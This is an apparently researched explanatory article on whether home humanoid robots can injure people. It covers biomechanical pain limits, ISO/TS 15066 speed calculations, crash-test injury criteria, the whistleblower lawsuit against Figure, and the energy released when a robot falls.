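However, the idea that pain comes before injury is partly an assumption. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, state it as the premise of their tests on 90 Korean men. The 16 bruises in Mainz are exceptions, since they appeared on people who had stopped the machine as soon as it hurt.

Pain tests also cannot show how much more load would cause serious harm, because the volunteers stopped long before anything could break. A rib might crack at twice the limit or at ten times the limit. A robot that exceeds a limit by a fifth may hurt someone without injuring them, but its maker cannot judge from the tables how dangerous the excess is.

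Nobody tested lasting pressure either. The Magdeburg rod recoiled as soon as the volunteer moved the switch. A person whose arm is stuck between a stalled robot and a kitchen counter may have to wait until somebody comes home, and a force that is mild for a few seconds could become painful or harmful over an hour.

This limitation is even more serious for the goal of ensuring that a person can overpower the robot. The volunteers were strapped in place and ended each test with a switch or a spoken word, so the experiments do not show whether a person could push the machine away. DGUV separately requires that trapped workers have a way to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the robot's brakes.

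### Who was not tested

The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults, and Muttray and colleagues warn that their results do not readily transfer to people who are ill. In Magdeburg, the organisers excluded anyone past working age, and doctors rejected candidates with conditions that might cause complications or distort the results. Neither study included children, frail older people or patients. All the volunteers were awake, because they had to report pain.

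The data have gaps even for healthy adults. The Magdeburg doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because nerves that control vital functions run close to it, and a blow might make someone faint and fall. Behrens and Pliske therefore estimated the neck's limits by adding 10% to those for the chewing muscle. Judging by the numbers of measurements, only men seem to have taken part in the tests on the pectoral muscle, so the limits for that part of the chest would include no data from women.

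More recent work has not widened the range of people tested. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* (2026) tested 11 men, leaving out women at the funder's request. It also excluded applicants with blood-clotting disorders or past injuries. Protecting such people from an experiment is reasonable, but household robots will operate around people with these conditions, and someone whose blood clots poorly may bruise badly from a knock that would barely affect a healthy volunteer.

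Factories can partly make up for these gaps by controlling who comes near the robot. BGIA requires that people exposed to collisions be healthy, that a plant physician clear them for the work, and that signs keep everyone else out. After any collision, the company should check whether the person is still fit to work. BGIA says these measures do not sufficiently protect against misuse or deliberate collisions. In a home, a five-year-old who hangs from the robot's arm is both misusing it and provoking a collision, and no physician has cleared elderly relatives to be near it.

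Setting lower limits for children and older people would require a different kind of evidence, because ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers press a probe on a small child until the child feels pain. Studies of the loads that injure children and older people could provide some of that evidence.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), funded a review of the draft of ISO/TS 15066 before the Mainz results were available. The report, *Collision and injury criteria when working with collaborative robots* (RR906), examined the evidence for the force limits, the methods of testing them and whether the approach would protect people adequately. HSE notes that the conclusions are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect its policy.

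*Be on guard for cobot safety* (Robinson, 2023) summarises several of those conclusions. The reviewers found little in the draft about how people behave around robots, how employers organise the work and how fast people move. They also objected that the criteria for an acceptable collision did not account for how often injuries would happen.

Both objections also apply in the home. A child running down a hallway adds their own speed to the robot's, so the impact may be much harder than one caused by the robot's movement alone. The limits also apply to each contact separately, but a nudge that an employee would accept once a month could be intolerable from a machine that bumps into its owner every day.

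In June 2026, HSE began working with industry on new practical guidance for cobots, according to HSE's *Britain's health and safety regulator to create its first ever joint industry* (2026). The guidance concerns only workplaces.

### The revision under way

The contact limits are being revised as ISO 15066-1, "Biomechanical thresholds and data". DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, an entry in the German standards body's list of projects, gives the start date as 23 June 2025. The full title refers to physical contact with "robots or moving machine parts", without the word "industrial", which may leave room for uses outside factories. An ISO working group on biomechanical data and test methods is in charge. DIN lists the project as approved but without a draft, so the new limits are still unknown.

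DGUV has submitted the Magdeburg results to the standards committees and expects the next revision to take them into account. If ISO adopted them in full, the permitted clamping pressure would fall by more than half at 19 of the 29 body points. Many cobots would then have to slow down or get more padding. The stricter table would still cover only healthy adults of working age, because the Magdeburg team tested no one else.

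## How does a force limit become a speed limit?

The force of a collision depends on the person as well as the robot, and it peaks within a few hundredths of a second. To keep it below a contact limit, engineers have to rely mainly on precautions taken before the robot touches anyone, usually a limit on its speed. ISO's 2016 specification has a formula that converts a force limit into a maximum speed, given the robot's mass and the part of the body it might hit. The formula also gives a rough idea of how light or slow a home humanoid would have to be.

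### Two masses and a spring

The formula treats a collision as two blocks with a spring between them. One block is the robot, the other is the body part, and the spring represents the skin, fat and muscle at the point of contact. It uses these quantities:

- m_R, the robot's effective mass, in kilograms
- m_H, the effective mass of the body part, in kilograms
- k, the stiffness of the spring, in newtons per metre of compression
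- v, the robot's speed just before contact, in metres per second
- F_max, the force limit for that body part, in newtons

Zanella and colleagues derive the formula from momentum and energy. Suppose the person is standing still. On contact, the spring slows the robot and pushes the body part away until both move at the same speed, v_c. At that moment the spring is at its shortest and the force on the body is greatest. Total momentum, which is mass times speed, has not changed, so:

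m_R × v = (m_R + m_H) × v_c

The robot arrived with a kinetic energy of ½ × m_R × v². The two masses now carry ½ × (m_R + m_H) × v_c², which is less, and the spring holds the difference. Replacing v_c with its value from the first equation gives:

Energy in the spring = ½ × v² × (m_R × m_H) / (m_R + m_H)

A spring that pushes back with a force F holds an energy of F² / (2k). Setting F to the limit and solving for the speed gives the rule:

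v_max = (F_max / √k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

The permitted speed is proportional to the force limit. Softer tissue or a lighter robot also raises the permitted speed, but less steeply. For example, halving the tissue's stiffness raises it by about 41%.

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains that ISO derives the same rule by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the body part absorbs all the kinetic energy that the two masses lose. Real impacts are rarely fully inelastic, but Zanella and colleagues show that the rule does not need this assumption, because the force peaks before the robot and the person either bounce apart or stay together.

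### A worked example for the chest

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reprints the values that ISO assigns to each body region. The chest has a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, an effective mass of 40 kilograms, and a force limit of 280 newtons for transient contact.

At 280 newtons, the spring has shortened by 11 millimetres and holds 280² / (2 × 25,000), or about 1.6 joules. A one-kilogram bag of sugar has that much energy after falling 16 centimetres. To stay within this limit, a robot with an effective mass of 2 kilograms may move at up to 1.3 metres per second. The maximum drops to 0.6 metres per second at 10 kilograms and 0.4 metres per second for a rigid 30-kilogram body.

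Home humanoids can move much faster than this. The product page for 1X's *NEO* lists a weight of 66 pounds (30 kilograms), a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second and a hand speed of 8.0 metres per second. At that hand speed, a hand would stay within the chest limit only if its effective mass were about 50 grams or less. A rigid 30-kilogram body walking into someone's chest at 1.4 metres per second would produce about 920 newtons, more than three times the limit.

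These figures do not show what NEO would do to a person, because its soft cover and flexible joints reduce the force, and 1X can make it move more slowly near people. But the gap is so large that the robot's light build cannot keep it within the limits at its top speeds, so software would have to slow it down.

The limits also depend on which part of the body the robot hits. Zanella and colleagues calculated speeds for the Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, averaged over many positions and directions. The arm could hit a chest at about 1.5 metres per second but a face at only 0.2. (ISO gives no impact limit for the face, so they used the clamping limit.) If the robot cannot tell which part of the body it might hit, it has to keep to the speed for the face. With ISO's simpler estimate of the arm's mass, that speed is 0.15 metres per second, or 0.10 if the head might be trapped, which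 is slow enough that a hand takes five seconds to reach across half a metre of table.

Behrens and Pliske propose a lower impact limit for the chest, 110 to 120 newtons, which would cut every chest speed given above by more than half.

The v in the formula is the speed at which the robot and the person approach each other. If someone walks at one metre per second into a motionless robot with an effective mass of 10 kilograms, the collision exceeds the chest limit. No speed limit on the robot can prevent this, but a lighter or softer robot would reduce the force of the collision.

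### When the body part cannot move away

If a person has their back to a wall, their chest cannot recoil, and the robot in effect hits an immovable object. Making m_H infinitely large represents this in the formula. The term 1/m_H disappears, which leaves:

v_max = F_max / √(k × m_R)

The next table compares the two cases for the chest and the hand, in metres per second, using the brief-impact limit of 280 newtons. ISO assigns the hand a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms.

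| Effective mass of the robot | Chest, free to move | Chest, against a wall | Hand, free to move | Hand, on a worktop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 1.28 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 0.72 |
| 10 kg | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1.36 | 0.32 |
| 30 kg | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.33 | 0.19 |

A wall behind the person makes little difference to the speed limit for the chest, which is already heavy enough to stay nearly still when a light arm hits it. A free hand is so light that it moves with the robot, but a hand on a worktop has to absorb all the energy, so a 10-kilogram arm must move about four times more slowly. If the robot keeps pressing, the force limit falls to 140 newtons and the allowed speeds for trapped body parts halve.

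According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO's method lowers the force limit for trapped body parts but still calculates the speed limit as if they could recoil. For a 10-kilogram robot arm and a hand trapped against a worktop, the method would permit 0.68 metres per second, compared with 0.16 if the calculation assumed the hand could not recoil. The researchers warn that the method may underestimate the risk, above all for the neck, arms and hands.

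ISO's definitions are also ambiguous. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) point out in *ISO/TS 15066* that the specification sometimes distinguishes the two kinds of contact by whether the body part can move and sometimes by how long the contact lasts. A cobot that hits a trapped hand and springs back at once fits neither description properly. For four commercial arms, an engineer who treated this as ordinary transient contact could allow about 1.25 metres per second, while one who treated the hand as immovable would allow 0.28 to 0.40.

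At home, hands rest on tables, children stand in corners and people lie in bed. A robot that cannot reliably recognise these situations would have to use the lower speeds all the time.

### How heavy is a robot's arm?

The robot's effective mass is the hardest number in the formula to determine. ISO offers a simple estimate:

m_R = M/2 + m_L

Here M is the total mass of the moving parts, and m_L is the payload, including any gripper. The estimate counts only half of M because the parts near a fixed base move little when the hand moves fast, but it counts the full payload because that moves with the hand. An arm with an effective mass of 2 kilograms therefore has to slow from 1.3 to 0.6 metres per second near someone's chest when it picks up an 8-kilogram load, which is about the maximum that 1X lists for each of NEO's arms.

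In reality, the effective mass changes with the arm's posture and the direction of the impact. If someone pushes sideways on the hand of a person's outstretched arm, the arm swings away easily. If they push along the arm towards the shoulder, they have to move much of the body. Engineers calculate this for a robot with a formula introduced by the roboticist Oussama Khatib:

1/m_R = uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u

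Here, u is the direction of the impact. M is now a matrix that describes how hard each joint is to accelerate, and J is a matrix that relates the movement of the joints to that of the contact point. Both matrices change as the arm bends.

ISO's estimate of the Franka arm's effective mass is 5.5 kilograms, while Kirschner and colleagues calculated 2.9 kilograms with the posture-dependent formula. ISO's estimate usually leads to lower speed limits. In the comparison by Zanella and colleagues, it reduced the permitted speeds to between 56% and 90% of the posture-dependent average, depending on the body region. But in some postures the arm's true effective mass is higher than ISO's estimate, so the permitted speed is too high.

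Posture also matters in real collisions. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2020) reports hundreds of collisions in which two cobot arms moved down onto a force sensor. At the same speed, the force could more than double depending on where in its workspace the arm struck. The force was generally higher near the robot's base and at lower heights.

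Both estimates are less reliable for an arm on a walking body. ISO's estimate assumes a fixed base, but a walking humanoid's torso and legs move too. If the robot walks into somebody with its joints held stiff, nearly all of its 30 kilograms takes part in the collision. Using half that mass in the formula would permit 0.54 metres per second against a chest, instead of the 0.43 permitted for the full 30 kilograms.

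Engineers can extend Khatib's formula to a walking robot, but the result depends on which foot is on the ground and how firmly the joints are holding the body up. Walking speed also adds to the speed of the hand, so a hand that reaches forward at 0.5 metres per second while the robot walks at 1.4 metres per second approaches a stationary person at 1.9 metres per second.

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi designed a software controller that makes a robot arm yield to outside forces as if it were lighter, which allowed higher speeds in their simulations. This could help prevent injuries, but it relies on software rather than a physical limit.

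### Contact area and padding

A sharp edge has to move more slowly than a flat palm because the pressure limit applies too. DGUV's impact limit at the breastbone is 240 newtons per square centimetre, so a baking tray edge that touches only 0.2 square centimetres may press with at most 48 newtons. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms would have to slow from 0.63 metres per second to 0.11.

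Doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed, as Zanella and colleagues note, but only while the pressure limit is stricter than the force limit. At the breastbone, the force limit becomes the stricter one at about 1.2 square centimetres, and a larger area no longer raises the permitted speed. Zanella and colleagues suggest raising the force limits for larger areas, arguing that the tabulated forces assume a contact of one square centimetre or less. But the force limits came from injury reports, and DGUV wants them to apply to broad, padded contact too, because a soft blow can still overload deeper tissue.

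Padding also helps by absorbing some of the energy. A pad and the tissue behind it act like two springs in a row, which are softer together than either is alone. If the pad is as stiff as the chest and thick enough not to flatten, the combined stiffness is half that of the chest alone, which raises the permitted speed by 41%.

Thin pads flatten before the force reaches the limit. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) therefore extends ISO's formula to include the energy that a pad can absorb. One commercial robot cover in the paper compresses by 16 millimetres and absorbs about 0.4 joules. For a trapped hand and the UR10e, a cobot arm with about 30 kilograms of moving parts, this cover raises the permitted impact speed from 0.26 to 0.35 metres per second. The chest can already absorb 1.6 joules, so the same cover would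 help less there, raising the permitted speed for a 10-kilogram arm from 0.63 to 0.70 metres per second.

A walking humanoid would need far more padding. If a rigid 30-kilogram body hits a chest at 1.4 metres per second, the padding and the chest together have to absorb almost 17 joules, of which the chest may absorb 1.6. A springy pad would have to compress by about 11 centimetres to absorb the rest without exceeding 280 newtons. Even an ideal foam that pushed back with constant force would have to compress by more than 5 centimetres, which is a lot for a robot that has to fit through doorways and reach into cupboards.

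The team also measured 2,250 collisions with two cobots and a conventional industrial robot. On the UR10e, padding reduced the peak force by about 40% when the target could move. In the clamped case, where the target could not move, padding reduced it by only 6%, partly because the soft cover delayed collision detection. When sensors in the cover triggered an emergency stop, the reduction was 56%. Most of the benefit in the clamped case therefore came from detecting the contact and stopping quickly, which again depends on electronics.

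### What the formula leaves out

The formula applies to a robot that coasts into a person, but a real robot's motors may keep pushing. Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms hits a chest that is against a wall, and its motors push with 100 newtons while the chest compresses by 11 millimetres. The motors add 1.1 joules, most of the 1.6 joules allowed, so the arm would have to arrive at no more than 0.30 metres per second instead of 0.56.

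Measurements suggest that this effect can be large. Svarny and colleagues used the force and duration of each impact to estimate the UR10e's apparent mass. In some slow collisions with a fixed target, the apparent mass was up to 60 kilograms, although the calculated effective mass was 12.5 kilograms. They suspect that the controller's reaction explains the difference.

Another test used a KUKA arm with collision detection switched off and no active protective sensors. The impact force exceeded 500 newtons even at low speeds. The formula permits this arm to move at up to 0.32 metres per second, on the assumption that the impact force will stay below 280 newtons.

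*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that stopping after contact is too slow to prevent most of the first force peak. In the chest examples above, the force in the formula's spring peaks 14 to 41 milliseconds after contact, whereas one of the stricter safety settings on the UR10e allows the arm 300 milliseconds to stop. A quick reaction still matters because it prevents a short blow from turning into a lasting squeeze.

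Kirschner and colleagues tested the formula by running four cobots into a device that imitates a trapped hand, at speeds that should have produced 280 newtons. The actual forces ranged from 228 to 427 newtons. For the Franka arm, they also tried the posture-dependent mass, which is more accurate in principle. The formula then gave a higher speed limit, and the force rose to between 347 and 413 newtons. ISO's overestimate of the arm's mass had apparently compensated for other effects that the formula leaves out.

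They also report that the formula greatly overestimates the force on a person's back. This result is less convincing, because the speeds they list for a trapped back are less than half what the formula permits. Svarny and colleagues provide better evidence that the formula can be too strict. They found that some impacts stayed within the force limit at four times the permitted speed.

Because of such errors, Kirschner and colleagues recommend measuring the forces instead of calculating them. Finding a safe speed for one contact position and one body part took them nearly an hour. A factory can test the few positions where a robot arm might hit someone. A humanoid that cleans a whole house takes up far too many postures to test them all, so its maker would have to calculate safe speeds with a generous margin or test a sample of the worst cases.

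Human tissue is also more complicated than a single spring. The DGUV's research institute, IFA (formerly BGIA), describes it with one stiffness for light compression and another for deeper compression. IFA's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022) adds that the effective mass of many robots rises when the contact is softer. Padding may therefore achieve less than the formula predicts.

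The formula can set a higher speed limit for contact with a child than with an adult, even when the child needs a lower one. ISO's body masses describe adults, and its specification cites a 1988 report on the bodies of male military aviators. Suppose a child's chest has an effective mass of 8 kilograms instead of 40, with everything else unchanged. The permitted speed for a 10-kilogram arm then rises from 0.63 to 0.84 metres per second, because a lighter body recoils more easily and its chest compresses less. But a child who recoils may fall and hit their head. DGUV requires that a robot not knock a worker over, but the formula does not account for falls.

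A speed limit also does little against slow pushing. A robot that leans on someone at 0.05 metres per second stays below every speed in the table but can still press with the full strength of its motors. Preventing that requires a separate limit on motor force, and the aim concerning overpowering depends far more on that limit than on speed.

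## What would it take for a home humanoid to injure someone seriously?

A robot would have to exceed the contact limits many times over to break most bones, but a fast or heavy humanoid could do that. The pain tests stopped well short of breaking any bone, so evidence on fractures comes mainly from car-crash research, which uses dummies and donated bodies. Roboticists began borrowing those methods in the 2000s.

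On the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), grade 2 is moderate, grade 3 serious, grade 4 severe and grade 5 critical. A simple skull fracture is only grade 2, and some facial fractures rank no higher. Most families would call either injury serious, so a maker of home robots has to prevent fractures as well as injuries of grade 3 or above.

### The Head Injury Criterion

The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) predicts the risk of head injury from how sharply the head accelerates:

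HIC = the highest value of (t₂ − t₁) × [ 1/(t₂ − t₁) × ∫ a(t) dt ]^2.5

- a(t), the head's acceleration at each moment, in multiples of gravity (g)
- t₁ and t₂, the start and end of a stretch of the impact, in seconds, with the integral running from one to the other

The square brackets contain the average acceleration over that stretch. An analyst tries every stretch up to a maximum length, usually 15 or 36 milliseconds, and keeps the highest result. A head that averages 100 g for 10 milliseconds scores 1,000, and one that averages 57 g for the same time scores about 250. The US car-safety standard FMVSS 208 allows an adult dummy to score up to 700.

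Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009), in *Requirements for Safe Robots*, point out that two pioneering robot studies calculated injury scores using acceleration in metres per second squared instead of g. That mistake makes the score about 300 times too high, so a mild bump can look deadly.

### Crash tests with robot arms

Haddadin's team at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested a lightweight 14-kilogram robot arm at the crash-test centre of ADAC, the German automobile club. The arm, which had an effective mass of about 4 kilograms in the posture they chose, struck a standard crash dummy at 0.2 to 2 metres per second. All the head, neck and chest scores fell in the lowest quarter of the range that Europe's car-rating programme colours green.

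The team then let the arm hit a volunteer on the chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to 2.7 metres per second, and on the head at up to 1.5 metres per second. The robot did not react to the collisions, and the volunteer was not injured.

Three industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kilograms struck a simplified dummy head. At 2 metres per second, the two heavier robots produced almost the same Head Injury Criterion (HIC) score, despite the tenfold difference in weight. Even at 3.7 metres per second, the heaviest robot produced an HIC of only 246.

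A free head can recoil, which explains why extra weight makes so little difference. Being hit by an enormous robot at 2 metres per second is about the same as running into a wall at that speed. For a given speed and stiffness, the peak force as a share of this maximum is:

√( m_R / (m_R + m_H) )

Haddadin and colleagues calculate that an effective mass of 17 kilograms produces 90% of the maximum impact force possible at a given speed. A rigid 30-kilogram humanoid that walked into someone's head would produce about 93%. Making it a few kilograms lighter would therefore barely reduce the force, while halving its speed would halve the force.

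Fast reactions did not help either. The impact peaked and faded within 6 to 10 milliseconds, before the load had reached the arm's joints. Triggering the reaction from a sensor at the point of impact did not change the injury scores. In simulations, more flexible joints made no difference to a blow on the head. The researchers recommend soft covering instead.

They concluded that a blunt blow at up to 2 metres per second is very unlikely to threaten the life of someone whose head can move freely, whatever the robot weighs. They also argued that the speed and force limits in ISO's rules of the time were more than ten times stricter than necessary. Those rules allowed people near a robot if it kept to 0.25 metres per second, 80 watts or 150 newtons. Their argument is fair for an adult standing in open space, but not for a child or someone whose head is trapped.

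### Broken bones and trapped heads

A collision can break a bone even when its Head Injury Criterion (HIC) value is very low. The weakest facial bone in the team's examples, the upper jaw, breaks at about 660 newtons, ten times the limit for clamping contact on the face. The bone behind the forehead withstands around 4,000 newtons, but only 2,000 to 3,000 if the contact area is small.

The formula that converts force limits into speed limits can also estimate the force of a blow to the jaw. With the stiffness that Haddadin and colleagues give for the upper jaw, a rigid 30-kilogram body moving at a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second would hit the jaw with about 880 newtons, enough to break it. The HIC would be only about 15, so a robot could have an excellent HIC and still break someone's jaw. Padding would reduce the force, and the researchers say their fracture estimates may be too pessimistic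 by a factor of two.

Tests on cadaver heads are more reassuring about the skull. Drops with less than 50 joules of energy usually caused no fracture, although another study found fractures at 37 joules. Drops from one to two metres, with 50 to 100 joules, caused a simple crack or worse. A head struck by a very heavy, rigid robot at 6.2 metres per second, the top running speed 1X lists for NEO, would be hit about as hard as in a two-metre drop. NEO's padding and lower weight would soften the blow, and a household robot has little reason to run.

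The risk rises sharply if the head cannot move away. Haddadin and colleagues simulated the same four robots hitting a trapped head at 2 metres per second, with each robot braking as hard as it could after contact.

| Robot's weight | Effective mass | Force on trapped upper jaw | Force on trapped forehead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 kg | about 4 kg | 1,200 N | 3,500 N |
| 54 kg | 12 kg | 2,200 N | 6,900 N |
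| 235 kg | 67 kg | 5,100 N | 16,300 N |
| 2,350 kg | 1,870 kg | 23,600 N | 86,300 N |

All four robots would break the jaw of a trapped head, and only the lightest would leave the forehead intact. At 1 metre per second, however, the lightest arm pressed on the jaw with 600 newtons, just below the fracture force. The robot's weight matters because a trapped head can't recoil and a heavier robot takes longer to stop. A trapped chest can also be injured, fatally if the robot is heavy enough. A report by the United Auto Workers union found that clamping accounted for most robot-related injuries.

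A slow robot can also break a bone if its arm is nearly straight. Near full stretch, a small turn of the elbow barely moves the hand, so the same motor effort produces a much larger push. People use this effect when they lock an elbow to hold a door shut. Haddadin and colleagues calculated that even their 14-kilogram arm could break a trapped upper jaw if contact began within about 27 centimetres of full stretch. Stopping the arm once the load on its joints reached a tenth of their maximum reduced that distance to about 2 centimetres.

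A limit on motor strength therefore does not always limit the force at the hand. But this calculation assumes that the robot's base is fixed. A free-standing 30-kilogram humanoid can lean on someone with at most its own weight, about 290 newtons, and it would slide or topple long before it could push sideways with 660 newtons. It could press harder by bracing itself against a wall or squeezing something between its arms.

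### Ribs, children and frail older people

Crash engineers judge blows to the chest largely by how far the chest compresses. The US crash standard FMVSS 208 allows 63 millimetres for a dummy the size of an average man. In ISO's model, the chest compresses by 11 millimetres at the contact limit for impacts, so a robot that stays within that limit should be far from breaking a healthy adult's ribs.

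The margin is smaller for older people, whose bones are weaker. Rescuers giving CPR push an adult's breastbone down by about 50 millimetres and often break ribs, especially in older patients. The dummies in the US standard represent an average man, a small woman and children, but not people with brittle bones.

Car-safety limits for child dummies offer some guidance on injuries to children. FMVSS 208 limits HIC to 570 for a three-year-old and 390 for a one-year-old, compared with 700 for an adult. It also limits chest compression in the three-year-old dummy to 34 millimetres. Experts derived these values largely by scaling adult data, since direct evidence from children is scarce.

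Injury limits from car-crash testing would make poor targets for a home robot. Society accepts some risk of injury in a car crash because crashes are rare and the alternative may be death. A robot that works around a child every day should stay far below those limits. Haddadin and colleagues warn that fracture data from cadavers vary widely and do not apply to children or elderly people, so a manufacturer cannot treat the 660-newton fracture force for the upper jaw as a safe limit for a toddler.

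### What NEO's rating means

1X lists a head injury criterion (HIC) score below 250 for NEO, compared with the car limit of 700. On the US government curve that Haddadin and colleagues use, a score of 246 corresponds to a 3.6% chance of a head injury of grade 3 or above. That risk is low for a car crash but would be high for a household robot that regularly bumped into people.

The rating is of little use without the test speed. The 2,350-kilogram industrial robot also scored below 250, at 3.7 metres per second. In the simple spring model, HIC rises with speed to the power of 2.5, and the team's two fastest tests with that robot fit this pattern closely. The industrial robot would therefore score only about 22 at NEO's walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, but about 890 at NEO's running speed.

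NEO's hands can move even faster, at up to 8 metres per second. The lightweight arm in DLR's simulation scored about 29 at 2 metres per second, which is equivalent to about 920 at 8 metres per second under the same scaling. If 1X achieved less than 250 with a hand at full speed, the rating would be impressive, because the hand must be much lighter or softer than that arm. But the rating would mean little if 1X tested the robot at walking pace, because almost any machine would have passed at that speed.

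The product page does not give the speed, which part of the robot hit the dummy, or whether the result comes from a physical test or a simulation. Buyers would also need to know whether 1X used an adult or a child dummy, which time window it chose, and whether the robot was carrying anything.

The rating also needs to hold when a 1X employee controls the robot remotely. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes a collision test of a robot whose target speed was 0.3 metres per second when it ran autonomously. Under remote control, it moved faster and exceeded the acceptable impact force.

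Even a well-documented HIC score would not account for many of the injuries that could happen in a home. A score of 250 over 10 milliseconds corresponds to an average force of about 2,500 newtons on a 4.5-kilogram adult head. Over 36 milliseconds, the same score corresponds to about 1,500 newtons, more than twice the force that breaks an upper jaw. Whether the bone breaks depends on where the blow lands and over how large an area, and the formula includes neither factor.

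A robot's finger can injure an eye without moving the head enough to show up in measurements of head acceleration. The neck needs separate measurements of force and twisting, because a robot could slowly push someone's head back while a chair held their body in place. Park, Haddadin and colleagues (2011) note in *Designing Optimally Safe Robot Surface Properties for Minimizing the Stress Characteristics* that safety criteria based only on impact force and head acceleration also miss cuts and bruises.

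*Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) argues that robots are more likely to injure hands and fingers than the heads, chests and necks that dominate car-crash data. The researchers struck pigs' front feet, as substitutes for human hands, with wedges, edges and sheet-like tools. They varied the robot's effective mass and speed to find how much energy causes each kind of wound. These impacts are closer than car crashes to what a robot might do in a kitchen, though a pig's foot only approximates a child's fingers.

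Padding can greatly reduce the force of the hardest blows. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a material that stays soft in normal use but stiffens on impact, which they also fitted to a 42-kilogram humanoid. When they dropped a 5-kilogram weight from one metre, a 12-millimetre layer of the material cut the peak force from 86,800 to 11,200 newtons.

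The remaining force is almost three times the force needed to break the bone behind the forehead. But the weight landed on a rigid sensor, and the force on a head would be lower because a head would give way and recoil. The test measured how well the material absorbs a blow, so a maker would still need a dummy to estimate the injury.

### The lawsuit against Figure

The most specific public allegation that a humanoid could seriously injure someone comes from Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety. He sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him for warning its executives about dangerous robots.

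Gruendel had run impact tests on Figure 02, the model Figure used in a trial at a BMW plant. Landymore reports in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* that, according to the complaint, the robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with twenty times the force that causes pain. Gruendel estimated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee when it punched a refrigerator, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 millimetres) deep in the stainless-steel door.

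The two multiples are at least compatible. Twenty times the 280-newton impact limit for the chest is 5,600 newtons, about twice the force that can fracture a forehead when applied to a small area. For a larger area, twice the fracture force would be about 8,000 newtons. But Landymore gives no value in newtons, and the measured force would also depend on what the robot hit, because a rigid sensor would record a higher force than a head that can recoil.

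*‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post on the complaint, lists further allegations. One robot came within two feet of kicking a person in the head. Figure dropped certification of an emergency stop, and it removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked. Employees worked near the robots without the required barriers or training.

Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. According to the blog post, Gruendel had received a raise and a positive review a few weeks before he was fired, and Figure told him it was dismissing him because of a change in business direction. That raises doubts about Figure's explanation for the firing, but it is not evidence about how hard its robots hit.

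No court had tested any of the claims at trial by early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026). A trial might not settle whether Figure 02 can fracture a skull, because Gruendel is suing over retaliation and wrongful termination. The law firm DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025) explains that the main California statute protects employees who reasonably believe that they are reporting a violation. He could therefore win without proving that the robot is capable of causing this injury, and could also lose even if it is. Figure could do more to settle the question by publishing impact tests of Figure 03, its current model.

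### What real use has shown

Humanoid makers said in mid-2026 that they knew of no serious injuries or deaths caused by humanoids, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. The same report mentions a humanoid that kicked a small child during a performance in China. If the makers are right, the child was not seriously injured, but the kick shows that a robot can hit a bystander even at a public event, where the organisers had good reason to prevent it.

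The makers' statement is only as reliable as their records. Gruendel alleges that Figure had no formal system for reporting incidents and near misses. When he set up an anonymous survey, some employees brought their safety concerns to him directly instead. A company without a formal reporting system may never learn of a bruise or a near miss, though it would probably learn of a serious injury such as a fractured skull.

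Much of the experience so far also comes from places that protect people in other ways. In an auto-parts factory, robots from the American company Agility work inside a Plexiglas cage. Figure's chief executive says the company has well over a thousand robots on its campus, but the people around them are mostly its own adult staff.

There is very little evidence from homes about how often humanoids seriously injure people. Figure's test in 30 homes consisted of 420 trials. Even if nobody was hurt and the trials were independent, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence only that the rate of serious injury is below about 3 divided by the number of trials, or one injury in 140 tasks. A family that gave its robot one task a day would reach 140 tasks in less than five months.

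Longer use would narrow the range slowly. If a thousand home robots each worked for a year without seriously injuring anyone, the true rate could still be as high as one serious injury a year for every 330 robots. At that rate, a million robots would cause about 3,000 serious injuries a year. To be confident of fewer than 100 a year, makers would need about 30,000 robots to work in ordinary homes for a year without a serious injury.

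## What can hurt a person even if every joint keeps to its force limit?

A home humanoid can fall on someone, drop a saucepan on their foot or spill hot soup over them without any motor exceeding its force limit. Engineers wrote the contact limits for cases where a robot strikes, pushes or clamps a person with its own body. In a fall, gravity supplies the energy, and a hot or sharp object can injure someone with hardly any force.

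*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events between people and humanoids into 12 types. The most common was a robot falling onto a person, with 18 events. Together with dropped objects or tools (11), harm from tools (9), and instability while a person and a robot carried something together (8), these falls make up more than a third of the total. The counts suggest that limiting joint force would leave many hazards in place, though they don't give a rate for homes or show how badly anyone was hurt.

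### The energy of a falling robot

A standing robot stores energy because its weight is well above the floor. If it topples, it can release up to:

E = m × g × h

- m, the robot's mass, in kilograms
- g, the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared
- h, the height of its centre of mass above the floor, in metres

A 30-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor can release about 265 joules when it falls, whereas a person's chest absorbs about 1.6 joules in an impact at ISO's limit.

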